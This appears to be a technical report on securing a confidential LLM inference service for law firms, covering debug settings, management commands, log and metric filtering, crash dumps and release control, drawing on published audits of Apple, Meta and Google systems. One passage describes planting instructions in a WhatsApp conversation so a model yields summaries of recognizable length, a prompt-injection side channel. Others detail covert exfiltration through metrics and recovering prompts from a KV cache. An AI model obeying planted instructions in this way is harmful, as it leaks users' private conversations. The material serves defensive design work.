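The debug modes that Fernhill's key service has to reject can also expose prompts, because turning one on doesn't change the software. On AMD and Intel processors, the attestation report records the debug setting separately from the software's measurement. A client that checks only the measurement could therefore send a prompt to a machine that runs the approved software but lets the host read its memory.

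| Hardware | Debug setting | What it exposes when enabled |
|---|---|---|
| AMD SEV-SNP | The debug bit in the guest policy, a set of rules fixed when the virtual machine starts | The host can have the virtual machine's memory decrypted, including prompts, keys and any weights in it |
| Intel TDX | The debug attribute of the trust domain, Intel's name for a confidential virtual machine | The host can read and change the machine's memory and processor registers |
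| NVIDIA GPUs | The GPU's debug interface, and the DevTools version of its confidential mode | Data on the GPU, such as prompts and weights, or performance counters that reveal something about that data |

In production, Fernhill needs all of these turned off and needs the client to check this. Meta's guest policy forbids debugging. It also forbids migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another host and requires exporting its memory. AMD's firmware enforces the policy, and the attestation report includes it, so the user's phone can refuse a machine with a weaker policy.

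The *OpenPcc* client rejects an Intel machine that allows debugging, and it rejects a GPU whose debug interface is enabled or whose secure boot is off. These checks, together with verifying the signature and the node's key, took a median of only 1.53 milliseconds. Obtaining the attestation took about two seconds, but the client can reuse the result for several minutes.

According to heise, Trail of Bits found that Meta's service initially had no security checks on its NVIDIA GPUs. The virtual machine now verifies its GPU during start-up and shuts down if the check fails. In confidential mode, the GPU also locks its performance counters and JTAG, a hardware port for testing chips. The phone checks the measurement of the software that verifies the GPU, rather than inspecting the GPU directly.

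Engineers still need somewhere to use a debugger. Apple gives outside researchers a virtual version of its node that runs on a Mac, with the software changed as little as possible. Fernhill can similarly give its own developers a debug build to run on invented prompts. This build would have a different measurement, which Fernhill would never add to the log that the law firms' software checks.

### A management interface with four commands

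Engineers need some control over a locked node, if only to take it out of service. Meta built TEE Secure Analysis, a service that runs inside the virtual machine and answers requests for diagnostic information. Its code is part of the measured image, so outside researchers can examine what it can do. It also limits how often anyone can run certain operations, because many small answers might together reveal something about users.

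Meta's Task Manager, which runs outside the protected machine, stores the list of people who may use this service. A hostile host could ignore that list, so the commands have to be harmless no matter who sends them, and access control can only reduce nuisance.

Fernhill could manage its nodes with four commands. The table assumes that a thief has stolen every credential needed to use them.

| Command | Input | Reply | Worst use by a thief |
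|---|---|---|---|
| Drain: finish current requests and accept no more | None | Accepted or refused | Taking nodes out of service, or forcing traffic onto the few that remain |
| Reboot | None | Accepted or refused | Cutting off users in the middle of a request |
| Install approved release | A release number | Accepted, or a numbered error | Bringing back an old release with a known flaw |
| Report health | None | Fixed numbers and status codes | Learning how busy a node is |

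Draining nodes changes where requests go, so a thief who has compromised one node could drain all the others and send every lawyer's questions to it. Fernhill should cap the share of nodes that anyone can drain at once and enforce the cap outside the node, since a single node doesn't have information about the whole fleet. To install a release, Fernhill can copy Meta, which starts new virtual machines with the new software, moves new traffic to them and shuts down the old ones. The running node then needs no installer. Fernhill also has to withdraw approval from flawed releases. The health report may contain only fields that Fernhill has approved in advance.

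Engineers will ask for more commands, usually after an outage that the existing ones didn't help with. Fernhill can ask four questions about each proposal to judge it against Apple's requirement that nothing may enlarge privileged access while the system runs.

1. Does the command accept anything other than a choice from a fixed list or a number within set limits?
2. Could the reply contain anything taken from a prompt, a key or the weights?
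3. After the command has run, can anyone see or do something that they couldn't before?
4. Would a thousand uses in a row reveal something that one use doesn't?

If the answer to any of them is yes, Fernhill has to reject or redesign the command. The first question matters because harmless-looking input can end up in a shell. In Meta's virtual machine, Bakos Lang and colleagues found a start-up script that passed a task number supplied by the host to `/bin/sh`, a shell program that was still present although nobody could log in to it. Meta now accepts only variables with expected names, and limits each value to 50 characters, which can only be letters, digits, underscores, dashes and dots.

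Suppose an engineer proposes `restart-inference`, for nodes on which vLLM has frozen. The command takes no input. It stops the program, restarts it from the read-only disk with the same settings, and replies "done" or "failed". Nobody gains any access from it, and the restart discards the requests that were in memory. A thief who sends it repeatedly can interrupt the service but learns only whether each restart worked. The command passes as long as Fernhill makes sure that stopping the program doesn't write its memory to a crash file.

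Another engineer proposes `show-file`, which returns the contents of a file so that staff can check a node's settings. It changes nothing on the node and would have shortened the last outage, but it fails the first three questions. Its input is a path, so the caller can name any file on the machine. On the version of Meta's machine that the auditors examined, a command like this could have returned the private key for users' connections. On Linux, it could also read the special files that describe running programs, some of which contain the environment variables a program started with.

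The engineer wanted to know whether a node has the right settings, and Fernhill can answer that without showing any file. A replacement, `check-settings`, takes the name of one settings file from a fixed list, compares the file's fingerprint with the expected value stored in the image, and returns "match" or "no match".

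## Choosing which logs and metrics may leave the server

A server without a shell still has to send some information out, because its engineers need to know when requests fail and why. It sends logs, which are records of events, and metrics, which are numbers that software reports at regular intervals, such as the share of memory in use. Both leave the server all day without anyone logging in. If a company removes the shell but doesn't restrict what programs log, its staff can still read prompts in the logs, more easily than with a debugger.

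### Ordinary logging and allow-list logging

In most software, a programmer can log any string from any line of code. To debug failing requests, she may log each one, which sends the prompts to a central store that many of her colleagues can search. She may also log prompts without noticing, because error messages from software libraries often quote the input that caused the error. Apple gives the example of a new version of an AI service that adds routine logging and happens to capture sensitive data, with no way for outside researchers to detect it.

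Detailed logs can expose secrets as well as prompts. According to Splunk's *Detection*, applications set to the DEBUG level in some 9.x versions of the company's log-analysis software could write keys and other sensitive strings to an internal index.

Masking gives only partial protection. The log on a Mac can replace a sensitive value with `<private>`, but the masking can be switched off. Apple's *Recording Private Data in the System Log* shows the same log entry first with the result of a security check hidden and then with it visible. Switching off masking is reasonable when a computer's owner is investigating a fault, but on an inference server it would let an operator read users' data again. Searching log lines for sensitive text doesn't work well either, because a filter can recognize a card number by its format but can't recognize a sentence about someone's marriage that way.

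With allow-list logging, nothing leaves the server unless someone has approved it in advance. In the strictest form, the company approves a set of message types, each with named fields that accept only certain values. An error-type field might accept only one of 40 codes, which leaves no room for a prompt. The list has to be part of the measured software. If Fernhill kept it in an ordinary settings file, an operator could add a field without changing the node's fingerprint.

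Apple's nodes have no general-purpose logging. Apple lets only pre-specified, structured and audited logs and metrics leave a node, after several independent layers of review. A background program called splunkloggingd filters the logs a node can send out, to guard against accidental disclosure. Apple publishes the program's source code under a limited-use licence so that researchers can examine it, and pays up to $50,000 for reports of accidental disclosure caused by a deployment or configuration mistake. Apple has also published source code for other components, including CloudMetrics and CloudRemoteDiagnostics, according to 9to5Mac.

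The "Management & Operations" chapter of Apple's Security Guide covers these tools. Apple summarizes it as "privacy-aware management, observation, and debug capabilities", according to the contents list recorded by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents. Apple's nodes therefore still support some debugging, although they have no debugger. The logs' destination needs protection as well as their contents, since a flaw in 2026 redirected Apple's telemetry.

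### One error's route to an engineer's screen

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), in the version of 20 October 2026, describes a log filter in enough detail to follow an error through it. Suppose Fernhill copies the design. A lawyer pastes a long witness statement into the chatbot, the GPU runs out of memory, and the inference program writes this line:

`Request 7f3a failed: out of GPU memory at 41,812 tokens. Input: "My client's husband has moved the savings..."`

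A common Linux logging program, rsyslog, saves an unfiltered copy of the line in a file inside the virtual machine, where nobody outside can read it. It passes a second copy to an export program, which drops any line that no rule allows. One central set of rules covers the supporting services that every protected machine runs, and each application's team writes the rules for its own messages. Fernhill has no rule that allows a message containing input text, so the export program drops the line.

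The engineer learns about the error from a separate, structured record. Meta's example contains a request ID, the operation, the class of error and a redacted stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program failed. The application removes sensitive text from each field before it builds the record. The record then travels over VSOCK to a gateway outside the protected machine, and from there to the company's logging system.

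The engineer can see that a node ran out of GPU memory while reading a prompt and which function was running, but not what the lawyer wrote. If 300 such records appear in the hour after a new release, she has good reason to return to the previous release. To find the cause, she can send invented prompts of increasing length to a test machine.

Fernhill would need to be careful when redacting structured records, because redaction happens in the application's own code and a mistake there could let text through. Stack traces are the hardest case because they have error messages attached. Fernhill could drop the messages and keep only function names and line numbers.

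An intruder on the machine could also read requests in the unfiltered file after they had left memory. Bakos Lang and colleagues warned that machine-learning software under stress may write fragments of conversations to disk through its error handling or debug logging. Fernhill could keep only a few minutes of entries in the unfiltered file, or not write it at all.

Finally, Meta exports logs without restriction during a set-up phase, which runs from the machine's launch until it has generated the key for users' connections and linked that key to its attestation report. Users can't send anything until this phase ends, and engineers get full details of start-up failures. The machine can't return to this phase. But Fernhill also has weights to protect, and a log line could expose the key that decrypts them, so Fernhill should switch the filter on before the node requests anything from the key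 service.

### Who approves a new field

At Meta, changing a filter rule requires a code change, which goes through review. The rules are part of the machine's image, so outside researchers can look for changes to them. Each application's team lists the log messages that help with troubleshooting and contain no user data, and must review the list regularly. Meta also requires what it calls a rigorous review of every exported counter.

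The process is weak because the team that wants a field also judges whether it is safe. Fernhill could let its reliability engineers propose fields but give the decision to someone who doesn't have to repair the service at night. That person needs to know how many different values the field can take and what other records someone could compare it with. Fernhill could also publish the list in plain language for the law firms, since few of them will want to read a software image.

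This process is deliberately slow. A new field can reach production only in a new release, so engineers have to diagnose an outage with the fields approved before it began.

### What two audits found

NCC Group's review of Meta's service covered logging and metrics, but none of its 21 findings concerned metrics. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues from a 12-week review. The table shows the findings from both audits that concern logs or what message sizes and timings reveal.

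| Finding | Auditor | Severity | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log lines with non-ASCII characters could pass the filter | Bakos Lang and colleagues | Low | Fixed in April 2025 |
| The filter's approval tags had no enforced format | Bakos Lang and colleagues | Informational | Fixed in April 2025 |
| Encrypted traffic reveals message lengths | Bakos Lang and colleagues | Informational | Meta accepted the risk |
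| The phone app could log sensitive data about inference | Trail of Bits | Low | Reported as addressed before release |
| The service did not mask the size of the model's output | Trail of Bits | Low | Reported as addressed before release |
| Splitting text into tokens could leak data through the processor's cache | Trail of Bits | Informational | Reported as addressed before release |

The outcomes in the last three rows come from CyberInsider's *WhatsApp private inference pre launch audit uncovered critical flaws* (2026), which reported that Meta had addressed every issue in the Trail of Bits review before release. heise reported only that Meta had fixed most of the critical issues. "Addressed" may include risks that Meta accepted, such as the message-length risk it accepted in the other audit. Meta now says it limits logging on the phone and prevents its staff from observing the size of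 traffic to any model that classifies users' messages.

The first two findings both concern the log filter, which could approve a line in two ways. A *pattern* in the filter's rules describes the permitted text. A *tag* is a label, such as `[XYZ_SERVICE_ALLOWED]`, that a programmer writes into the log message. Meta's internal guidance recommended tags, because a pattern can become outdated when someone rewrites the message. But a tag approves the whole line, so if a programmer later adds a variable containing user text to a tagged message, the filter still lets the line through.

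Meta's design documents called for an extra check to reject any line containing non-ASCII characters, such as emoji, accented letters or Chinese text. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that the code didn't perform this check, and Meta then added it. The check would catch a leaked prompt in Arabic, but most English prompts would pass because they contain only ASCII characters.

The auditors also showed how a tag could match by accident. If `ALLOWED_TAG` marked safe lines, the filter would also pass a line marked `DEFINITELY_NOT_ALLOWED_TAG`, because the second tag contains the first. Meta's actual tags had square brackets, which prevented this, but the code didn't require them. The filter now checks the format of its tags when it starts. Fernhill could avoid the problem by exporting only structured records with fixed codes instead of free text.

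### What harmless-looking fields reveal

Even a log that contains no text can reveal something about the user. Fernhill's engineers want to log the number of tokens in each prompt because longer prompts use more memory and take longer to process. But a count of 41,812 tokens could match one particular witness statement. Anyone who has a copy of the statement can run it through the same tokenizer, add the length of the chatbot's standing instructions, and compare the total with the log. A match would suggest that a lawyer had asked about that document.

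The length of a response can also reveal information about a conversation. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that a malicious participant in a WhatsApp conversation could plant instructions that make the model produce a summary of a recognizable length. Someone who can see response lengths could then identify summaries of that conversation.

A request identifier reveals nothing by itself, but it lets engineers, and anyone else with the records, match entries from different machines. Suppose Fernhill's front-end server, which is outside the protected machine, records which law firm sent request 7f3a. A node then logs the same identifier with the error code `BLOCKED_VIOLENCE`. Someone with both logs can tell that the firm asked about violence, although neither log contains any of the question's text.

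Precise times can link the two logs even without an identifier. If the front end forwarded only one request at 14:03:07 and a node logged an error half a second later, the two records probably belong together. Meta reduces this risk by sending connections through Fastly, an outside company whose relay hides the user's internet address. The auditors noted that Fastly and Meta could still link requests to users if they pooled what each knew about timing and volume. In Meta's October 2026 design, requests for some features go directly to the chosen machine after the connection is set up, which may reveal the user's internet address to Meta. For those features, Meta could potentially use precise times in a node's logs to link requests to users without Fastly's help.

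Totals are safer than individual records, but only on a busy server. Suppose a server reports every 10 seconds how many tokens it has processed since it started. In the afternoon, the increase between two reports covers dozens of prompts. At three in the morning, it may cover only one, in which case the increase is that prompt's exact length.

Meta exports its services' own counters without filtering them inside the protected machine, because they contain only numbers and, in its view, no user data. A running token total would also contain only numbers, so privacy depends on the people who review the counters. Software outside the protected machine collects these counters, and a configuration file then selects which ones go to Meta's monitoring system. A host administrator might therefore be able to read counters that never appear on an engineer's dashboard.

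Meta is stricter about the operating system's figures. It exports processor and memory use for the whole machine but not for each program, along with disk use and a few GPU readings such as temperature and power draw. It also limits how often it exports these figures, because frequent readings could show when individual requests started and finished.

### What each remedy costs the engineers

**Rounding** replaces an exact value with a range. Fernhill could report the witness statement's length as between 32,769 and 65,536 tokens, a range that would include many other documents. But engineers would then have more trouble diagnosing a fault that affects only prompts above 40,000 tokens, because it would look like occasional failures across the whole range. Rounding also achieves little if staff can read the length from network traffic. The auditors recommended that Meta pad its messages to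 standard sizes, using a method that increases the amount of data by about 12% on average.

**Aggregation** combines the figures from many nodes before anyone reads them. This hides individual requests, but it also hides faulty nodes. For example, if 50 nodes handle equal traffic and one starts failing 30% of its requests while the others fail 0.1%, the overall failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.7%. Engineers can tell that something is wrong but not which node is failing. The figures must be combined inside a protected machine, because otherwise whoever runs that step can read each node's figures.

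With a **delay**, the node holds its records and releases them later in random order. This makes it harder to match records by time, unless they still carry exact timestamps. But alarms arrive late, and engineers lose the order of events, which often shows which failure caused the others. Fernhill could send a count of failures immediately and delay the details.

**Sampling** keeps only some of the records, perhaps one in a hundred. Most users then never appear in the logs, but those who do are as exposed as before. Sampling also makes rare faults hard to find. If an error occurs 20 times a day, Fernhill has only about an 18% chance of recording it on a given day.

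**Removing identifiers** prevents the simplest kind of matching. But it also stops engineers from following a request between machines, which matters in a service like Meta's, where several models may contribute to one answer. Nobody can find the record when a lawyer complains that her question failed, either. Fernhill could give each error a random reference and send it to her inside the encrypted response. She could pass it to the support staff if she wanted them to look up the error.

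For the failed request, Fernhill might combine these remedies as follows.

| Information | Ordinary log | What Fernhill lets out |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text of the prompt | Nothing |
| Kind of error | Free text | One of 40 codes |
| Prompt length | 41,812 tokens | A range, counted across all nodes |
| Time | To the millisecond | To the nearest five minutes |
| Request identifier | The same on every machine | A random reference sent only to the lawyer |
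| Node | Name | Name |

Fernhill keeps the node's name because its engineers need it to find broken machines. At night, when a single lawyer may be using the service, even a five-minute interval could identify her. Fernhill could hold the detailed records until at least 100 requests have passed through the node, but it would then learn more slowly about faults that appear at night.

### How much hostile code could send out

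These remedies assume that the software inside the node reports accurate figures. A hostile program could hide a message in them. For example, it might report a temperature of 61.37 degrees instead of 61.34 and use the last digit to encode part of a letter. The filter would pass the value because temperature is an approved field and 61.37 is plausible.

An invented example shows how much such a channel could carry. A node sends 200 metrics of 16 bits each every 10 seconds:

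200 × 16 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 320 bits per second

This comes to about 3.5 megabytes per node per day, enough for roughly 576,000 words of plain text at six characters a word. Fernhill could lower the total to about 288 kilobytes, or 48,000 words, by reducing the metrics to 8-bit values sent once a minute, but that is still enough to hold many legal questions.

Both totals assume that the program controls every bit. If it changed only the lowest four bits of each 16-bit value, to keep the engineers' graphs looking normal, it could send about 864 kilobytes a day at the original rate. But the totals leave out log records, whose order and timing can also carry a message.

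A smaller channel protects model weights the most, because they are so large. At the lower rate, a single node would need about 950 years to send out a 100-gigabyte model. A fleet of 1,000 compromised nodes, each sending a different part, would need just under a year at that rate and 29 days at the higher rate.

Reducing the metrics barely protects encryption keys, because a 256-bit key easily fits into a single one of the smaller reports. If that key decrypts the weights, a thief who can reach the encrypted copy in storage doesn't need to send the weights out through the metrics.

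Meta lists its log filter as the defence against leaks through logging, whether accidental or caused by a malicious change to the service. The filter is well suited to accidents, because a prompt logged by mistake isn't disguised as permitted data. Malicious code could encode prompts as permitted values, such as temperature readings, so the filter can only limit how fast the data leaves. Keeping such code out of the image is better protection, and Meta tries to do this by requiring several people to review what goes into a build.

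That review can't stop an intruder who gets in later by exploiting a bug, but frequent restarts can limit how much data the intruder leaks. If Fernhill restarted its inference software every hour and used the smaller metrics, an intruder confined to that software could send out at most 12 kilobytes, or about 2,000 words, through the metrics between restarts.

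## Handling crash reports and memory dumps

A log filter checks only the messages that a running program writes. When a program crashes, the operating system may copy its whole memory to a file, including text that no programmer meant to log. Engineers value that file because it often shows the fault directly. On an inference server, it can also contain every conversation in progress.

### What a crash leaves behind

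Suppose Fernhill's inference program tries to use an invalid memory address while processing a lawyer's witness statement. Linux stops the program and records signal 11, the code for a segmentation fault, which contains no information about the lawyer.

Engineers usually want a stack trace too. Each entry, or frame, is an address in the program's code, and together the frames show which function called which. Engineers may also want the contents of the registers, the small storage slots inside the processor. Registers hold only about 2 kilobytes in total, but programs use them to copy text and encrypt data, so they can contain part of a prompt or a complete encryption key.

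A partial dump adds the working memory of the functions that were running. A full dump is the core dump described earlier, which covers only the CPU's memory. NVIDIA's CUDA software can write the GPU's memory to a separate dump when code on the GPU fails.

| Item | Typical size | What it can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Error code | A few bytes | The kind of fault |
| Error message | Up to several kilobytes | Text from a prompt; keys if a programmer included them |
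| Stack trace | 512 bytes for 64 frames | The functions that were running; user text if the stack is damaged |
| Registers | About 2 kilobytes per thread | Pieces of prompts; whole keys |
| Partial dump | Kilobytes to megabytes | Prompts and keys in recent use |
| Full processor dump | Gigabytes | Prompts, keys, and any weights in the processor's memory |
| GPU dump | Up to hundreds of gigabytes | Weights, the KV cache and intermediate calculations |

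### How much a GPU dump exposes

The KV cache takes up much of the space. For every token in a conversation, the model stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, in each "key-value head" of each layer. (These keys have nothing to do with encryption.) Take a model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, lists of 128 numbers, and 2 bytes per number:

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 lists × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

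A 10,000-token prompt therefore leaves about 3.3 gigabytes in GPU memory. A 64-frame stack trace, at 8 bytes per address, takes 512 bytes, about 6.4 million times less.

A model with 70 billion weights of 2 bytes each occupies 140 gigabytes. Four GPUs with 80 gigabytes each would then have at most 180 gigabytes left for the cache, enough for 54 prompts of this length. A single dump of all four GPUs could therefore expose the model and questions from 54 lawyers.

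A memory dump might include prompts the server has already answered, because releasing memory doesn't erase it. vLLM also normally keeps cached results so that a later prompt with the same opening can reuse them. Meta turns off persistent caching, so each request's cache lasts only as long as the request.

The cache contains numbers, but someone with the model's weights can often turn them back into text. In the first layer of a standard model, a token's value list depends only on the token itself, because the model hasn't yet combined it with the rest of the conversation. A thief can calculate that list for every token in the model's vocabulary, perhaps 128,000, and then look up each stored list to find its token. The first layer's values take 2,048 bytes per token, so about 20 megabytes of the 3.3-gigabyte cache is enough to recover the whole prompt. A full GPU dump also contains the weights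 needed for the calculation.

The prompt's original text is far smaller. At about four characters per token, 10,000 tokens of English fit into 40 kilobytes, so even a partial dump of a few megabytes could hold many prompts. Fernhill can't protect its users just by limiting the size of its dumps.

### Storm-0558 and the missing crash dump

In 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft linked to China, used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge login credentials and read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition*, published that September, suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump.

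According to that account, a system that signed logins crashed in April 2021. Microsoft's software should have removed the key from the crash dump but failed because of a race condition, a fault that depends on the order of events. Staff then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the company's internet-connected network, and credential scanners missed the key. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. Microsoft called this the most probable route, but it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

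On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the post, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. It still thought operational errors had let the key leave the signing system and that the hackers had accessed it in a debugging environment through the engineer's account. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) reported that Microsoft had admitted to the Board in November 2023 that its September account was inaccurate. Microsoft publicly corrected the account only after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so. The Board found that Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

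The case therefore shows how hard it can be to trace a secret two years later, once the relevant logs are gone, but not that a crash dump leaked a signing key. If Fernhill let dumps leave production, it would need a lasting record of what each one contained and who opened it.

### Turning dumps off

Fernhill could avoid the problem by never writing a dump. On Linux, this takes more than one setting. An administrator can set the maximum size of a core dump to zero, but the kernel doesn't apply that limit when it passes the dump to a crash-handling program, so that program has to enforce it. A separate tool, kdump, can save the machine's memory after the kernel crashes. An environment variable can switch on GPU dumps, so Fernhill must prevent the host from setting it. The most reliable approach is to build the kernel without support for core dumps, leave out kdump and hard-code the GPU settings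 in the measured image.

Google has turned off core dumps in the production programs of Private AI Compute. In a review for Google completed in November 2025, NCC Group checked the settings of the three programs that, according to Google, process raw user data. Google then crashed each of them while the auditors watched by screen share, and none produced a core dump.

The auditors still found two other routes. The tool that Google's engineers use to investigate crashes displayed each program's standard error, where programs write error messages. Two settings in the program that runs the model also enabled a "remote core dump" feature, which Google said collects metadata without exposing the contents of memory. NCC Group had to rely on Google's internal tools for the demonstration and could not confirm that user data never enters any other program.

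Without dumps, engineers may be unable to tell two bugs apart if both end in signal 11. Security staff also lose evidence, because a crash can be the first sign of a failed break-in and the unsaved memory may have held the attacker's instructions.

### Sending only a stack trace

A stack trace lets engineers distinguish most bugs without copying memory. The node can send each frame as the fingerprint of a program file and a position within that file, instead of a function name. Fernhill keeps a symbol file from the build outside production, which maps each position to a function name and line number.

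A stack trace can contain user text if the stack is damaged. In a buffer overrun, a program writes more data than the space set aside for it can hold, and the excess can overwrite the addresses that make up the trace. If the excess came from a prompt, eight bytes recorded as an address might be the letters `divorced`. A trace of 64 such addresses could contain 512 characters.

Meta guards against this by leaving out any frame that it can't match to a function. Fernhill decodes its traces elsewhere, so the check has to happen on the node. Otherwise the letters would already have left the node by the time the decoding failed. The node can drop every address outside the program's code. The bytes of `divorced` would fail this test because they form a number far above any address a Linux program normally uses.

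Hostile code could still encode a message in a stack of valid addresses. If it could choose freely among 50,000 functions, a 64-frame stack would carry about 125 bytes, enough for three 256-bit keys. Fernhill should therefore limit how many crash reports a node can send in an hour.

vLLM runs on Python, so an ordinary stack trace would mainly list the interpreter's internal functions. Fernhill also needs the Python trace, which gives file names, functions and line numbers, but Python ends that trace with an error message.

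### Why redaction misses things

If a program expects a number and receives the words "husband's savings", Python's standard error message repeats them. Pydantic, a library that vLLM uses to check incoming requests, normally includes part of any rejected value in its error messages. A programmer can turn this off, but many other libraries have no such setting.

Meta's field-by-field redaction works when the application's team knows which fields can contain user text, but a library update can add quoted user text to a message that used to be safe.

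Google uses a broader rule. Its software attaches a marker to any processing that involves user data, and the marker follows the work between programs. When the logging software detects the marker, it removes every string that a programmer didn't write into the source code. In the line `Input rejected: husband's savings`, only `Input rejected:` would remain. Google described this system after NCC Group warned that standard error might expose user data. Google acknowledged that a bug could defeat the redaction and said automated tests look for such bugs.

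The rule applies to log messages, but a crashing program can write to standard error without using the logging software. For example, when an uncaught exception stops a C++ program, the C++ runtime usually prints the exception's message. Fernhill should therefore discard standard error on production nodes once they start accepting prompts.

Redacting a memory dump is much harder because memory has no labelled fields. A scanner can recognise a private key in a standard text format by its heading, but the same key in raw form looks like any other random bytes. Memory may also hold several copies of a prompt, as network data, text, token numbers and cached values. Fernhill could exclude certain areas of memory from Linux dumps, but its programmers would have to find every area that might hold a copy.

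Bakos Lang and colleagues listed scrubbing crash dumps among the objectives of their code review for Meta, but none of their findings concerned it. Meta's white paper explains how the company protects stack traces but doesn't mention dumps of processor or GPU memory, so readers can't tell from it whether Meta disables them, scrubs them or keeps them inside the protected machine.

### Locking the dump with several keys

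Fernhill could instead save complete dumps and make them hard to open. The node would encrypt each dump with a public key built into its measured image. Fernhill would split the matching private key into five shares and give them to people such as its head of security, an outside auditor and a representative of the law firms. Decrypting a dump, even a stolen one, would require any three of the shares.

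However, once they agree to open a dump, an engineer can read every prompt in it. This is approved access, so Fernhill could no longer tell the lawyers that its staff have no way to read their questions. The dump also preserves text that the node would otherwise have discarded, so a thief who collects enough shares years later can still read it. Apple rules out keeping user data after the reply, even for debugging.

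An operator might also send a request that triggers a known bug, to cause a crash and capture what other users are asking at that moment, and the approvers would have no sign that the crash was deliberate.

Google's design includes a milder version of this arrangement. According to NCC Group, Google removes as much user data as possible from any crash dumps that exist and requires two people to take part before anyone can see one (dual control). These measures are a backup to turning dumps off.

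### Reproducing the crash elsewhere

Engineers can collect as much memory as they need from a test node that holds only invented prompts, because the dump contains no user data. If the bug doesn't depend on the model's output, Fernhill can also fill the test model with random weights, which keeps the real weights out of the dump.

The difficulty is reproducing the crash. Suppose a bug affects one request in a million. A test node that handles 10 requests a second would need about 28 hours, on average, to trigger it once. For a 95% chance of seeing it, Fernhill would have to run the test for about three and a half days. These figures assume that invented prompts cause the crash as often as real ones, but the bug may depend on an unusual character or on several requests arriving together. If the cause is a faulty GPU, a test on another machine may never reproduce it.

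The virtual version of Apple's node has similar limits. Apple says it had to adapt the kernel and the start-up process, and that the virtual node reaches the Mac's graphics hardware through a software layer. A fault in the server's own hardware or kernel may therefore not appear in the virtual node. Apple doesn't explain in its post about these tools what a production node does with a crash report.

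### A crash report for Fernhill

Fernhill's best choice is to turn off all memory dumps in production, send a short crash report instead, and collect full dumps only from test nodes.

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Release | The number of an approved release |
| Program | A name from a fixed list |
| Error | One of 40 codes |
| GPU fault | The fault number from NVIDIA's driver, or none |
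| Stack trace | Up to 64 positions within approved program files |
| Python trace | Up to 64 file names, functions and line numbers from the image, without messages |

The GPU fault number helps engineers decide whether to look for a bug or replace a part. For example, NVIDIA's driver uses 48 for a memory error the GPU can't correct and 79 for a GPU the computer can no longer reach.

A separate small program should build the report, because the crashed program may have damaged its own memory and cannot be relied on to redact anything. The small program needs permission to read the crashed program's stack, which is the kind of access a debugger has. Fernhill therefore has to include it in the measured image, ensure that it accepts no commands from operators, and restrict what it can send to the fields in the table.

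When the lawyer's request causes a crash, the engineer receives signal 11, the release number and a trace ending in the function that copies KV cache blocks. If 12 nodes send the same trace on the day of a new release, she can suspect the release before she knows the cause. She then runs the release on a test node with random text and takes a full dump when it crashes.

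## Controlling software updates and configuration

Fernhill's crash reporter, its log filter and its lack of a shell all depend on one software image, which Fernhill will replace every few weeks. Anyone who can approve a new release can undo all three. The new image might contain an SSH server, or an extra filter rule that lets message text through. Fernhill would list the new image's measurement in the transparency log, and the law firms' software would find the entry and send its questions. Every check would pass, because attestation and the log show only that a node runs an image Fernhill has approved.

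Approving releases is therefore a form of operator access. It is slower than using a shell and leaves more evidence, but it needs no login and can reach every node at once. A dishonest engineer would probably avoid anything as conspicuous as a shell. The error field in Fernhill's logs accepts one of 40 codes. If a new release let that field hold 200 characters of text, supposedly to make debugging easier, each failed request could leak about 33 words of a lawyer's question from the node.

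### From a code change to a lawyer's question

A release starts as a change to the source code, which a second engineer reviews. The author can get a malicious change approved if the reviewer is an accomplice or approves long changes without reading them closely. The code history records the change and both engineers' names, but it is usually private, so only the company can find the evidence.

A build server then turns the source into an image. Someone who controls that server can add a program that appears nowhere in the source, so the reviewers couldn't notice it. The only trace is a mismatch between source and image, which outsiders can find if they can rebuild the image exactly. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reported in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* that Apple's published source doesn't allow an exact rebuild. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from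 auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* reports that Meta has added automated build pipelines that verify where an image came from.

An employee who can use the **signing key** can sign an image that never went through review. If the key stays inside a hardware module that records each use, the record will contain a signature with no matching release. If hackers obtain a copy of the key, as Storm-0558 did with a Microsoft signing key, their signatures may go unrecorded.

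A signed release can receive users' data only if the client also finds its measurement in the transparency log. Anyone allowed to add entries can list a bad release. The public entry is strong evidence, but it contains only a fingerprint, so someone has to examine the image to learn what the release did. A retired release with a known flaw also stays in the log, and the client will keep accepting it unless it separately enforces a minimum release number.

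Deployment staff, or the automation accounts that act for them, control the **rollout**. They could put a bad release on a single node. Suppose Fernhill has 200 nodes, requests go to them at random, and one law firm asks 40 questions a day. The chance that at least one of the firm's questions reaches the bad node is about 18% on any given day. Over 20 working days it is:

1 − (199/200)^800 ≈ 98%

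The attacker would get a few questions from nearly every firm but couldn't choose which ones. An attacker who could also steer traffic would get every question from a chosen firm. Apple makes steering difficult by keeping users' identities from the load balancer. Requests carry a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, an outside relay hides the user's IP address, and each device encrypts its request for only a subset of nodes. A bad rollout leaves evidence in the deployment records, and also on the user's device if the client saves the measurements it has checked.

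The last step is the **client check**, which whoever supplies the client can leave out. SecurityWeek reported that Apple has published the source code of Thimble, the component that enforces the log rule on its devices, but Apple also writes those devices' updates and could remove the check in one. An installed program leaves a copy that someone can examine later. A web page leaves much less evidence, since the server could send one firm a page without the check and everyone else the normal page. Fernhill should therefore give the firms an installed program, preferably one that an outside company builds and distributes.

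Much of this evidence is visible only to Fernhill. Fernhill could have the client require an auditor chosen by the law firms to add a second signature to every release. A dishonest employee would then need to deceive or recruit someone outside the company. The auditor would have to read even minor releases, which would cost money and delay routine fixes.

### What Apple's publication delay permits

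Outsiders can learn from Apple's log that a new release exists before they can examine it. Apple promises to publish each production image within 90 days of listing it, or once relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. Husain and Nguyen (2026) note in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* that, according to Apple's Security Guide, the delay applies to some releases in specified circumstances.

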